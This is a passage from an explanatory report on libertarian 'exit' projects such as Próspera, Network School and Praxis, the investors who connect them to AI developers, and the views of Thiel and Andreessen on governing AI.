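In December 2022 the company filed its claim for about $10.7 billion at ICSID. Progressive International, a left-wing campaign group, calculated that this was two-thirds of the government's planned budget for 2023 and called the sum unpayable.

Honduras argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first, relying on a sentence in its 1988 decree approving the ICSID convention. The convention lets a country set this condition, but Honduras had put the sentence inside its own copy of the convention, between the last article and the signatures. The tribunal found no evidence that Honduras had ever notified ICSID of the condition, and Honduras does not seem to have raised it in four earlier cases. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) reports that the tribunal rejected the objection in February 2025.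 The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Honduras had done anything wrong.

The claim is now much smaller. In its memorial, dated October 2025 and made public in January 2026, the company asks the tribunal to order Honduras to restore its rights and compensate it for its losses in the meantime. If the tribunal will not do that, the company wants $1.63 billion. In either case it wants another $1 million for damage to its reputation and the intimidation of its staff. Its consultants estimated that its business plan would have been worth an average of $10.6 billion had Honduras let it go ahead, but the company writes that it is not seeking that sum. The old figure still appears in the press, including in the headline of El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), from June.

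Even $1.63 billion is about ten times what the company had raised, because the consultants based the figure on the income they expected the zone to earn. By Progressive International's measure, it would be about a tenth of the government's annual budget. Honduras could pay that, but with difficulty. The company has reserved the right to change the amount.

In April 2026 ICSID published another decision against Honduras. The government had asked the tribunal to rule on its remaining objections separately, before the main dispute. The tribunal refused because the objections overlapped too much with the main dispute, according to Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

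In February 2024, Castro's government had given notice that Honduras would leave ICSID. The withdrawal took effect that August, but leaving does not end a case that has already started. Nasry Asfura of the National Party became president in January 2026, and Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August. *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (Proceso Digital, 2026) presented the return as protection for future investments. Rejoining did not revive the zones, which *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described as legally void a month later.

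Próspera still operates, and the party that invented ZEDEs is back in power. Yet in September 2026 the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing two men linked to the zone of treason and usurping public functions, after one of them took an oath as its "civil prosecutor". According to Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, the attorney general argued that no appointment under the ZEDE system could be valid after the Supreme Court's ruling. He also expected the arbitrators to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to see what the company had built. Próspera responded to the complaint the next day by proposing talks with the government, El Heraldo reported in *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). In October, Tercera Información warned of a new push to bring the zones back.

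### Medical trials in Próspera

Próspera's medical companies are the clearest case so far of using one of these projects for regulatory arbitrage in a new technology. In the United States, a new drug must usually go through three phases of human trials under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell it, which can take a decade. In Próspera, a company in a regulated industry can follow the rules of one of several dozen approved countries or propose its own. It must also carry liability insurance. The idea is that an insurer, who must pay if patients are hurt, will demand sensible precautions without the delays of a state regulator.

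Minicircle, a Texas company, has used this freedom to test a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own ageing, flew to Roatán in 2023 for the injection, which was advertised at about $25,000. In early 2024 Próspera also hosted Vitalia, a gathering of several weeks for people who want to speed up research on ageing. Lantern Bioworks, another American start-up, planned to charge visitors $20,000 for a genetically modified mouth bacterium meant to prevent tooth decay.

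Supporters argue that the people who take these treatments are mostly well-informed adults risking their own health, and that patients die while regulators deliberate. Both points have some force. But other patients can benefit only if somebody learns whether the treatments work, and small trials among paying enthusiasts are a poor way to find out. People who have spent $25,000 on an injection and also exercise hard, eat carefully and take dozens of supplements may well gain muscle without the injection. No treatment first sold in Próspera has won approval from American or European drug regulators.

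The tooth bacterium also tests the assumption that customers bear all the risk. Mouth bacteria pass between people who kiss or share spoons, so a customer's partner or child might get the modified strain without agreeing to it. The danger is probably small in this case, but neither Próspera's rules nor its insurers provide an obvious way to get those people's consent.

Medical arbitrage works because the patient travels. An American can fly to Roatán for treatment, and the FDA has little power to stop him. A company that wants to sell the same injection in Texas still needs the FDA's approval. The zone therefore suits expensive treatments that people take once. It would be much less useful for a daily pill, or for any product that customers expect to buy where they live.

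This kind of arbitrage doesn't need a new jurisdiction either. In 2015 Elizabeth Parrish, who runs the American company BioViva, took two experimental gene therapies in Colombia to avoid the FDA, and clinics in Panama and Mexico have sold unproven stem cell treatments for years. Lantern Bioworks soon got around the problem at home by offering its bacterium to Americans as a cosmetic for about $250. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only the first phase of trials. Advocates of longevity research had campaigned for the law through the ordinary legislature, a route that Friedman and Taylor's theory implies should rarely succeed.

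### Network School

Srinivasan's own attempt to put his book into practice, Network School, was smaller and cheaper than Próspera. He opened it in 2024 as a 90-day programme in a hotel in Forest City, on the Malaysian coast opposite Singapore. Members paid about $1,500 a month for a room, meals, a gym, and workshops on technology and business. The first group had 128 people, and the school later had several hundred guests at a time, according to Calcalist's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some members complained about mould and a shortage of women. Srinivasan replied that he was dealing with the damp and that members were there to work.

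Forest City had plenty of room for the school. A Chinese developer had planned the city for 700,000 people, but built only about 15 percent of it and filled about 1 percent. Malaysian officials at first welcomed the school, and in the spring of 2026 the digital minister called it an "emerging destination for global technology talent".

The trouble started on 10 July, when the school advertised its campus as a man-made island near Singapore and people online worked out where it was. A pro-Palestinian group then accused it of bringing in Israelis on passports from other countries. Malaysia does not recognise Israel and generally bars its citizens. Srinivasan had left himself open to such an accusation in 2023 by calling the strategy of acquiring land and pursuing self-determination "tech Zionism".

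Immigration officials investigated and reported no evidence that anyone had broken the rules on travel documents. On 21 July the local council nonetheless revoked the school's business licence and ordered all its activities to stop from the following day. The state government publicly supported the decision. The council's stated reason was its finding that the company was using premises licensed as an office for other activities (Ang, 2026, *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*). The state government accused the company of operating without a valid licence (The Star, *Network School heading to Kazakhstan after Johor operations halted*).

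Srinivasan maintained that the allegations were false and that the school had followed Malaysian law. Before the closure, he had asked to meet the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and threatened to freeze investments in Malaysia, but the school still closed. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice backed by a threat of exit, but the group had little leverage because it consisted of a few hundred people renting hotel rooms.

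Both accounts may be partly right. The school may well have breached its licence by running a hotel, gym and college on an office permit. But it had operated openly for about two years, and the council acted eleven days after the accusation spread, so a licence breach alone seems unlikely to have closed it that week. The affair also spread beyond Johor. Malaysia ordered one person with American and Israeli citizenship to leave, and the US State Department summoned the Malaysian ambassador.

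By 22 July Srinivasan was in Kazakhstan, where he signed a five-year memorandum with the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The ministry wants the new campus to help make the country a regional centre for AI. The two sides plan AI courses, joint research, support for start-ups, and conferences. Srinivasan also promised faster visas and an easier process for companies moving their legal home there.

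This is the most direct link so far between a network state project and AI policy, but it is modest. The reported terms contain no exemption from Kazakh law and no promise of computing power. Kazakhstan is separately planning a very large data centre campus with partners such as Nvidia, and it would want foreign AI companies regardless of Srinivasan's ideas about new countries. A school for a few hundred founders and engineers could bring people and start-ups to Kazakhstan, but it is far from being able to train a frontier model.

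### Praxis

Praxis started in 2019 with larger ambitions but no land. Its founders, Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan, wanted to gather an online community and then build it a city, much as Srinivasan later recommended. They raised about $19 million from venture capital and cryptocurrency investors, recruited members online, and held dinners and parties for them in New York.

In October 2024 Praxis announced $525 million of new financing. Nearly all of it was a commitment from GEM Digital, an investment firm that buys digital tokens, and Praxis could draw the money only as it met certain conditions, so the figure makes Praxis look richer than it was. Praxis also had no site, which left it little to spend the money on. A host government that wants proof of money before granting land will not be much reassured by financing that becomes available only afterward.

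Brown spent years looking for a site. He first hoped to build on the Mediterranean and talked to officials in several countries, but reached no agreement. In 2024 he visited Greenland, and later wrote that he had gone there to try to buy it. He learned that many Greenlanders want independence from Denmark but rely on a large Danish subsidy, and suggested that taxes from a new city could replace it. The argument had some basis, since money is a real obstacle to Greenland's independence. But Greenlanders who want independence have no obvious reason to prefer relying on a start-up instead of Denmark, and their government did not take up the idea.

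In September 2026 Praxis chose Uruguay, where it plans to build under ordinary Uruguayan law. This makes the project far more likely to happen, because Uruguay is stable and welcomes foreign investors, and Praxis does not need to persuade anyone to give up sovereignty. It also keeps less of the original idea, since Uruguay's Congress will make the residents' laws and its courts will settle their disputes. Members may still prefer the architecture and neighbours to those at home. Praxis may ask for special terms later, once it has residents and money to bargain with, which would be consistent with Srinivasan's plan.

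### Depending on a host

All of these projects needed the consent of an existing state, including the Thai cabin, whose owners thought they didn't need it. Support from national leaders was not enough to protect a project. Próspera lost its president's support at an election, and a city council closed Network School even though a federal minister had praised it.

When promoters lost their hosts' consent, their response depended mostly on what they would have to leave behind. Network School rented its rooms, so Srinivasan could announce a new home within a day. Próspera had bought land and built on it, and it went to arbitration. Adam Smith's distinction between mobile capital and immovable land describes the difference well.

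The arbitration is philosophically awkward for Próspera, which was founded to offer an alternative to ordinary government and now relies on a treaty between governments. If it wins and Honduras refuses to pay, it will need the courts of other countries to seize Honduran assets. In its memorial, Honduras Próspera describes the ZEDEs as political subdivisions of Honduras and special zones in general as lawful expressions of sovereignty. It does not claim to have left the Honduran state. This is a sensible legal argument, and it brings the company closer to Romer than to Friedman.

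The memorial also contains the best evidence that such zones can last. It cites a 2019 United Nations survey that counted at least 5,383 special economic zones in 147 economies. Most offer little more than tax and customs breaks, but a few, such as the Dubai International Financial Centre, have their own commercial law and courts. Dubai's government created that centre and profits from it, so the government has little reason to close it. Próspera's profits would have gone mainly to its shareholders, and Castro could campaign against it with little risk to herself.

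Promoters of exit reply that most start-ups fail, and that people who set out to found new societies as if they were companies should expect most of those to fail too. Early settlements in America collapsed before others succeeded. On this view, Network School's departure from Malaysia was a success, because one government turned against it and another offered it a home almost immediately. Srinivasan said that several countries had made offers. If governments compete for such projects, a hostile one loses the project to a competitor, which is how Tiebout's model should work.

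This argument has some merit. Nine years is a short time to judge an attempt to found cities, and the members of Network School seem to have lost little beyond some rent and a good deal of convenience. But moving quickly is easiest for people without children at school, a mortgage or a local job. When a start-up fails, most of the loss falls on investors who agreed to the risk. If Próspera fails, some of the loss will fall on people in Crawfish Rock who work there, and perhaps on Honduran taxpayers, who did not choose to invest in it.

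The reply must also be testable, since otherwise any number of failures would fit it. A reasonable test is whether later projects win more autonomy than earlier ones, as promoters learn and governments grow used to the idea. So far they have won less. Honduras certified Próspera in 2017 with plans for its own police and courts. In 2026 Network School got a memorandum about visas and AI research, and Praxis accepted the laws of Uruguay.

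## The people and money that link exit projects to AI

Journalists who connect exit projects with AI repeatedly name six people: Thiel, Andreessen, Srinivasan, Buterin, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Their ties to exit projects vary greatly in strength. Founding a project or writing its manifesto takes years. Investing directly takes money and a decision about that particular project, but someone who invests through a fund may never have made that decision, because the fund's manager picks the projects. Praising a book or speaking at a conference takes almost no time or money. Gifts to nonprofits are unusually good evidence of belief, because the donor gets no stake to sell later at a profit.

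### Pronomos Capital

Many of the ties run through one small venture fund, Pronomos Capital. Patri Friedman incorporated it in August 2019 and left his engineering job at Google to run it. The fund invests in local companies, which negotiate with governments, look for tenants and hire retired British judges to apply rules based on common law. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Hottest New Thing in Seasteading Is Land* reported that Friedman had raised about $9 million, well short of his goal, and that more than half of it came from Thiel. Andreessen, Srinivasan and Roger Ver, an early promoter of bitcoin, also invested. Pronomos also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Naval Ravikant, who founded the investment site AngelList, as backers.

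The total later reached at least $13.3 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The New VC Idea That Surely Won’t Backfire*. That is very little money by these investors' standards. In January 2026, Andreessen's partner Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had raised over $15 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

Pronomos has backed Próspera, Praxis and Itana, a planned business zone near Lagos, but a founder who takes its money may not share its ideology. Itana's founding investor, Iyinoluwa Aboyeji, wants a place where Nigerian companies can incorporate easily. When The Daily Beast asked whether he shared the fund's interest in experimental government, he called it an American culture war and said Nigerians did not import those.

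### Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan

Among investors who do not run an exit project themselves, Thiel has the strongest record of supporting exit. He gave the Seasteading Institute $1.7 million, according to The Daily Beast, although Bloomberg Businessweek found that he had stopped giving by about 2014. In a 2009 Cato Unbound essay, he also named cyberspace, outer space and the sea as possible escapes from politics.

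He also funded AI early. From the mid-2000s he gave more than $1 million to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to stop advanced AI from harming people. His firm Founders Fund was an early investor in DeepMind, and he was among those who pledged money to OpenAI when it started in 2015. He already owned shares in Facebook, now Meta, when he published the 2009 essay, but Facebook was years away from being a leading AI developer, so the essay is unlikely to have been a cover for his AI investments. He was paying for both seasteads and AI safety research in the same years, so his exit views do not imply an obvious AI policy.

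Andreessen's ties to exit projects are weaker. He invested in Pronomos and wrote an admiring blurb for *The Network State*. He also defended Srinivasan's 2013 talk on leaving the United States, and later hired him as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The firm owns shares in several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral.

He also invested in California Forever, a company that bought farmland northeast of San Francisco to build a city for about 400,000 people. Lynch reports that Srinivasan counts it as part of his movement. That seems too broad a definition of exit, because the city would be under Californian law and its promoters needed county voters' approval. Its chief executive rejects the label "tech utopia". Its investors also include Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Laurene Powell Jobs, neither of whom has shown much interest in leaving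 the American state.

Srinivasan has the closest ties to exit projects but fairly minor ones to AI. Besides his book and Network School, he invested in Pronomos and Praxis, and Pronomos Capital's *Our People* lists him as an adviser. The database LittleSis names him as a part-owner of Próspera. He is a small investor in AI. StartupIntros, a funding database, lists him among the backers of an $18 million round in 2025 for Catena Labs, which builds payment tools for AI agents.

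### Altman, Praxis and Próspera

Altman's link to Praxis is Apollo Projects, a venture fund he set up with his brothers Max and Jack. Empower Innovation's *Apollo* says the fund backs "moonshots", ideas that most investors find too risky. Massinvestor's *VC Apollo Projects* says Max ran the fund day to day and Sam sat on its investment committee. Sam therefore probably had a say in the decision to back Praxis, whereas Thiel, as an outside investor in Pronomos, may not have had a say in its decision about Próspera.

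The stake is still weak evidence of what Altman believes. Apollo planned to put $3 million into each company, and Fundable's *Apollo Projects* lists Praxis as one of 14 investments, alongside a mining company and several climate ventures. PipeSeed's *Sam Altman* credits him with 115 investments. He has put far more effort into other unusual ventures, such as Helion and Worldcoin, both described in Fortune (2023). Helion is a fusion company, and Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project he co-founded in 2019 that scans people's eyes. Worldcoin overlaps with crypto sovereignty in offering private money and a private form of identification, but its founders have promoted it mainly as a way to prove that an online user is human.

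The evidence for a tie between Altman and Próspera is thinner. Newser's *Is This the Future?* (2024), summarising a long New York Times report, says the company is backed by venture funds "tied to the likes of" Thiel, Altman and Andreessen. It does not name Altman's fund, and Próspera is not among the Apollo investments that Fundable lists. The Spanish-language news podcast El Hilo named Altman and Thiel as people behind the project, without mentioning the funds. Mother Jones, in an article that Magzter carries, referred more carefully to venture firms that Thiel and Andreessen had backed, and did not mention Altman in that sentence. At most, Altman seems to have an indirect stake in Próspera, and nobody has shown that he chose it.

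Thiel's documented share of Próspera's funding is small, though Lynch and many other writers call the company "Thiel-backed". If Pronomos had put its whole $13.3 million into Próspera, and nothing into Praxis or Itana, it would have supplied about 8 percent of the more than $166 million the company reports raising, and Thiel's own part would be smaller. He may have a larger stake that nobody has documented. Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* reports that Brimen raised money through nearly two dozen American and Cayman companies and approached Thiel among others. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell who owns what.

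### Armstrong and Buterin

Armstrong is linked to Próspera through his company, Coinbase. In January 2025, Próspera (2025) announced that Coinbase Ventures had bought a stake, without giving the amount, and cited a shared mission to increase economic freedom. A company would be likely to present a new investor that way. Coinbase also has a commercial reason to invest, because it earns money when people use cryptocurrency, and Spear's describes bitcoin as central to everyday life in Próspera. Armstrong's link to AI is also through Coinbase's investments. Coinbase (2026) includes Catena Labs in the news from its venture arm's portfolio.

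Buterin organised Zuzalu, a two-month "pop-up city" on the coast of Montenegro in the spring of 2023, and others have since copied the format. He does not run an AI company, but he is a major donor to AI safety. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth about $665 million, fifty times what Pronomos had raised. The makers of a joke currency had sent him the tokens unasked, so the gift cost him less than the figure suggests. Even so, it is the largest known gift to an AI cause by any of the six, and the institute campaigns for much stricter limits on advanced AI.

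| Person | Exit project | Kind of tie | Amount and date | AI role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Seasteading Institute | Donor | $1.7 million, from 2008 | Early funder of DeepMind, OpenAI and AI safety research |
| Thiel | Pronomos | Investor in the fund | More than half of the first $9 million, 2019 | As above |
| Thiel | Próspera, Praxis | Investor through Pronomos | Unknown | As above |
| Andreessen | Pronomos | Investor in the fund | Undisclosed, 2019 | His firm owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral |
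| Andreessen | *The Network State* | Endorser | 2022 | As above |
| Srinivasan | *The Network State*, Network School | Author, founder | 2022, 2024 | Small investor in AI start-ups |
| Srinivasan | Pronomos, Praxis | Investor; adviser to Pronomos | Undisclosed, from 2019 | As above |
| Altman | Praxis | Investor through Apollo Projects | Undisclosed, by 2023 | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Altman | Próspera | Reported link through an unnamed fund | Unknown | As above |
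| Armstrong | Próspera | Investment by his company | Undisclosed, 2025 | His company invests in payments for AI agents |
| Buterin | Zuzalu | Founder | 2023 | Donor to AI safety groups |

### The leading AI developers

Most founders of the leading AI developers have no known tie to an exit project. The links usually come from investors, and some are too remote to be meaningful.

OpenAI's known ties to exit projects are Altman's stake in Praxis, Thiel's early pledge to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's shares in the company. Microsoft, for years OpenAI's largest corporate backer, has no known ties to these projects. LittleSis also lists Bedrock Capital, which has invested in OpenAI, as a part-owner of Próspera.

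Anthropic's founders have no links to exit projects, but two of its investors do. Founders Fund co-led a financing round in February 2026. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed, put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 and also backed Praxis. These investments do not show that Anthropic sympathises with network states. Bankman-Fried invested in many things, and the administrators of his bankrupt companies sold the Anthropic shares in 2024.

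DeepMind took early money from Founders Fund, but Google bought the company in 2014 and has funded it since. DeepMind's founders have no known ties to exit projects. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, suggested at a 2013 conference that part of the world be set aside for technologists to try experiments that existing rules forbid, but no known project came of it.

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, has no known exit project. Thiel was the company's first outside investor and sat on its board until 2022, and Andreessen joined the board in 2008. Both got involved because of Facebook's growth as a social network, well before the company became a serious AI developer.

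xAI has the most direct link, because Elon Musk founded both it and the rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Srinivasan cited Musk's plan for a colony on Mars as an example of exit in his 2013 talk. SpaceX's satellite internet service has even asked customers to agree that no government on Earth has authority over activities on Mars. But Musk has mostly defended the colony as insurance against human extinction, and someone could want that insurance while being quite content with the government of Texas.

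Mistral's founders have no known ties to exit projects, though Andreessen Horowitz led one of its early funding rounds. The founders and main funders of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have no known ties either.

Nous Research, a much smaller developer that uses the Solana blockchain in training its open models, is a more likely case of shared ideology. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture firm Paradigm provided almost all of a $50 million funding round for Nous. Paradigm is also Praxis's largest backer. North Island Ventures, an earlier investor in Nous, has a stake in Próspera. If developers could train powerful models on scattered computers, governments would find the training hard to stop, much as May hoped encryption would make trade hard to stop. But Paradigm and North Island both specialise in cryptocurrency, which explains their investments about as well as a belief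 in exit does.

### Why venture investors might favour exit

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks Silicon Valley's political philosophy grew out of its business model. In *No Exit Opportunities*, published in American Affairs, he argues that political ideas there spread mainly through investor pitches and business plans, and that people generalise from what worked for them. An engineer at Microsoft with a good idea does better to leave and start a company than to persuade his boss. Srinivasan drew this lesson in his 2013 talk and applied it to countries. Uber similarly broke local taxi rules, expecting them to change.

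Farrell thinks much of the idealism is sincere, and that this makes it harder for investors to notice how conveniently their ideals match their businesses. His account also helps explain why big established companies behave differently. Companies that already dominate a market have less reason to leave a country whose rules they can influence. Microsoft worked hard on its relations with governments after its antitrust troubles in the 1990s, and Google was close to the Obama administration.

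This explanation is too broad. Many venture investors share the same business model, but very few have paid for a seastead or a charter city, so something else must separate Thiel from the rest. Tanner Greer, a conservative writer on China, objected to Farrell's essay during a debate about the books that Silicon Valley people read. Farrell conceded in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture* that his own account was the "more reductive" one. Books probably matter in Thiel's case, given what *The Sovereign Individual* seems to have meant to him.

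Olivier Jutel, who studies venture capital at the University of Otago in New Zealand, starts from the venture investor's meaning of "exit", which is selling a stake to another company or on the stock market. He told the journalist Duran in *The Cult of Venture Capital Wants Your Future* that fund managers invest mostly other people's money, charge a yearly fee of 2 or 3 percent, and keep about a fifth of the profit when they sell. Howard (2024) adds in *The rapacious ambivalence of VC investment* that investors can profit at the sale whether or not the future they promised arrives.

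Jutel argues that the network state carries this way of making money into politics. A founder describes a future society, investors buy an early claim on it, and its land and tokens become new things to speculate on. *Crypto/Space* (Howson, Rosales and colleagues, 2024), which Jutel co-wrote, argues that blockchain projects depend on particular physical places for much of their speculative value, however virtual they look. Praxis is a good example. Its large financing deal depended on listing tokens on a public exchange, so early holders might have made money before construction began.

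But the two kinds of exit are nearly opposites. An investor who sells his shares needs a buyer, a working market and courts that enforce the sale, and he usually stays in the country and invests again. Jutel partly recognises this. He told Duran that venture capitalists, whose funds have recently done worse than the stock market, now hope for an "exit through the state", meaning government contracts and public support for AI infrastructure. If he is right, these investors need the US government far more than they need an exit project like the one on Roatán.

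His description of the industry as desperate is also hard to reconcile with its fundraising. Founders Fund raised $6 billion in the spring of 2026, including $4.5 billion from outside investors such as sovereign wealth funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026). That money reflects investors' hopes for future returns more than it reflects past returns.

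A simpler explanation is that rich investors make many small, odd bets. Venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so it is normal for them to buy cheap stakes in strange ideas. This is enough to explain Altman's investment in Praxis, and probably Andreessen's in Pronomos. Friendship may explain some of the others. Friedman bought shares in Thiel's company Palantir in 2009, a year after Thiel first funded his institute, and Srinivasan had worked for both Andreessen and Armstrong. Neither explanation accounts for why Srinivasan wrote a book about founding countries and then spent years running a school for people who want to found them.

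### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what they predict investors will do next:

- If exit stakes are just small bets, they should stay small, and investors should drop them when they fail and show no particular pattern in their other politics.
- If Farrell is right, views should change with holdings. An investor whose money moves from start-ups to defence contractors or dominant AI companies should lose interest in leaving and want more influence over the government at home.
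- If Jutel is right, investors should sell when the story is most valuable, even if nobody has built anything.
- If they believe in exit, they should keep paying after the prospect of profit has gone, give money away, or move to the new places themselves.

Srinivasan passes the last test fairly easily, because he moved Network School to another country within days of losing its campus. Thiel's record is mixed. His gifts to the Seasteading Institute suggest belief, as does his return to the idea with Pronomos after the first attempt had produced nothing. But by then he had stopped giving to the institute and was buying a stake in a fund that could make him money. Altman has done nothing beyond the original investment that would suggest belief.

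Jutel's prediction is the hardest to check because Pronomos, Praxis and Próspera are private, so any early backers who have already sold their stakes did not have to disclose it.

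## What exit-minded technologists say about governing AI

Exit ideology shapes views on AI most directly through the fear of world government. If the freedom to leave keeps governments decent, then global rules are dangerous, however sensible each one looks, because nobody can leave. Thiel, who has made this argument at the greatest length, came to it from an earlier belief that technology would give people somewhere to go.

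### Thiel's escape from politics

In his Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), Thiel wrote that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. He believed that voters did not much like capitalism, and the response to the financial crisis had persuaded him that trying to educate them was futile. He wanted libertarians to look instead for "an escape from politics in all its forms". He thought no truly free places were left, so technology would have to create some. He considered seasteads a realistic gamble, but warned that an escape into cyberspace might turn out "more imaginary than real" and that settling space would take until at least the second half of the century.

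Thiel's essay describes a "deadly race between politics and technology" that a single inventor might decide, though it does not mention AI. Someone who believes this will dislike anything that slows inventors down. Thiel also wanted more governments to choose from. Lynch quotes his view that to increase freedom "we want to increase the number of countries". Lynch also cites the historian Quinn Slobodian, who explains that Thiel expected states with more competitors to hesitate before raising taxes. By that reasoning, a world government would be less hesitant because it would have no competitors.

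### A state with no outside

Thiel explained his fear of world government in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He framed it in terms of the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules the world shortly before it ends. He thinks the Antichrist could be a person, an ideology or a system, and is unsure how literally to take the prophecy. He had noticed that the Antichrist takes over the world without any plausible method in two early twentieth-century works of fiction. He thinks the atomic bomb supplied a method, because people who are frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a world state from whoever promises to prevent it.

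Applied to AI, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each cause a catastrophe.
2. A ban in one country achieves little if others carry on, so frightened people will ask for worldwide control.
3. Controlling AI means stopping anyone from programming it, and so watching "every keystroke everywhere".
4. A worldwide authority with these powers would have no rival, and nobody could escape its taxes or its mistakes.
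5. Hardly anyone worries about such an authority, so people should worry about it more than about the catastrophe.

Thiel wondered what tax rates would be in a world state that people could not leave, and compared such a state to "East Germany with no escape". His point about escape follows fairly directly from the work of Tiebout and Hirschman.

Thiel's claim about keystrokes is much weaker. Developers train frontier models in very large data centres, so inspectors could watch those and ignore what people type at home. Thiel could reply that better methods will let people train dangerous models on ever smaller computers, so inspectors would have to look in more places. That is a serious problem for a ban lasting decades, but a much smaller one for a limit of a few years.

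An agreement about one technology leaves people free to change countries for other reasons. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants, but a family can still move from a high-tax country to a low-tax one. States can also leave treaties. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a nuclear bomb. That is a good reason to doubt that arms treaties turn into world governments, but it also explains why people who fear AI want stronger enforcement than most treaties have.

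Neglect of a danger may be a reason to study it, but it does not make the danger more likely or more harmful. Governments guard their sovereignty fiercely, and a world state looks more remote than several of the catastrophes on Thiel's list.

Thiel does not reject every international agreement. In the same interview he accepted that trade treaties might be worth having if people who distrust free trade negotiate them. He also granted that new technologies are dangerous, but thought stopping them would be worse. Without growth, he argued, people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and end up with a more authoritarian government. That argument does not depend on exit, and many people with no interest in leaving their country would accept it.

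### The lectures, the Pope and China

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the Antichrist's "legionnaires", because he thinks they want a world government that would stop science. Thiel once funded the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.

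This is unfair to at least Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines what governments would have to do if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, but it does not recommend that they do it now. Yudkowsky wants states to agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI models, and to enforce the halt with military force if necessary. His proposal is drastic, but it would not restrict most of science.

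Thiel returned to exit in the lectures when he talked about money. He counted tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that American citizens cannot escape tax anywhere in the world. He also described the United States as both the natural centre of resistance to a world state and the natural place for one to begin, and offered no programme for dealing with this.

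Fortune (2026) reported that Thiel began another lecture series in Rome in March. In July he published an essay on the same theme with Sam Wolfe in First Things, a religious journal. The long extracts from it in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) are about Pope Benedict XVI's fears and the theologian Hans Küng's plan for a global ethic, and do not mention AI. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, considered the essay and lectures together and concluded that Thiel's Antichrist looks like everyone who might regulate his investments. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. His better objection is that it prevents debate, since nobody can discuss the details of an AI law with people they regard as servants of the Antichrist.

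At the Aspen Ideas Festival that month, Thiel made a different argument. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he said that Pope Leo XIV was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because the Pope's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States and help China. *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, by the theologian Bär (2026), describes the same remark. This argument is based on national rivalry rather than exit, since people who dislike AI restrictions could still leave if only democracies imposed them.

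Thiel had been much less sure about China two years earlier. In a podcast interview from August 2024, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he suggested that the Chinese Communist Party might slow AI down on its own, because AI would probably tighten the party's control but might also loosen it. He also said that global governance of computing power sounded worse to him than the reckless AI development it was supposed to prevent. His opposition to a worldwide regime has been steady and fits what he wrote in 2009, before AI companies were worth much. His case against regulation at home has changed with the politics of the moment, so commercial interest explains it at least as well as his 2009 views do.

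### Andreessen and Srinivasan on central control

Andreessen's opposition to AI rules depends much less on exit. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, so any slowdown would kill people. He called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a long campaign against technology. But he counts only the deaths that a delay would cause and leaves out any caused by a faulty or misused system, so his argument cannot settle whether a particular delay is worthwhile.

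The manifesto shares some ground with the exit movement. It praises decentralisation, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can never know enough. Its "patron saints" include Romer and the economist David Friedman, Patri's father. One of its enemies is the "Universal and Homogeneous State", the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's name for a final world order in which everyone is an equal citizen. But Andreessen does not propose that anyone leave. When he writes about exit, he means a failing seller leaving the market. He also wants America and its allies to be strong.

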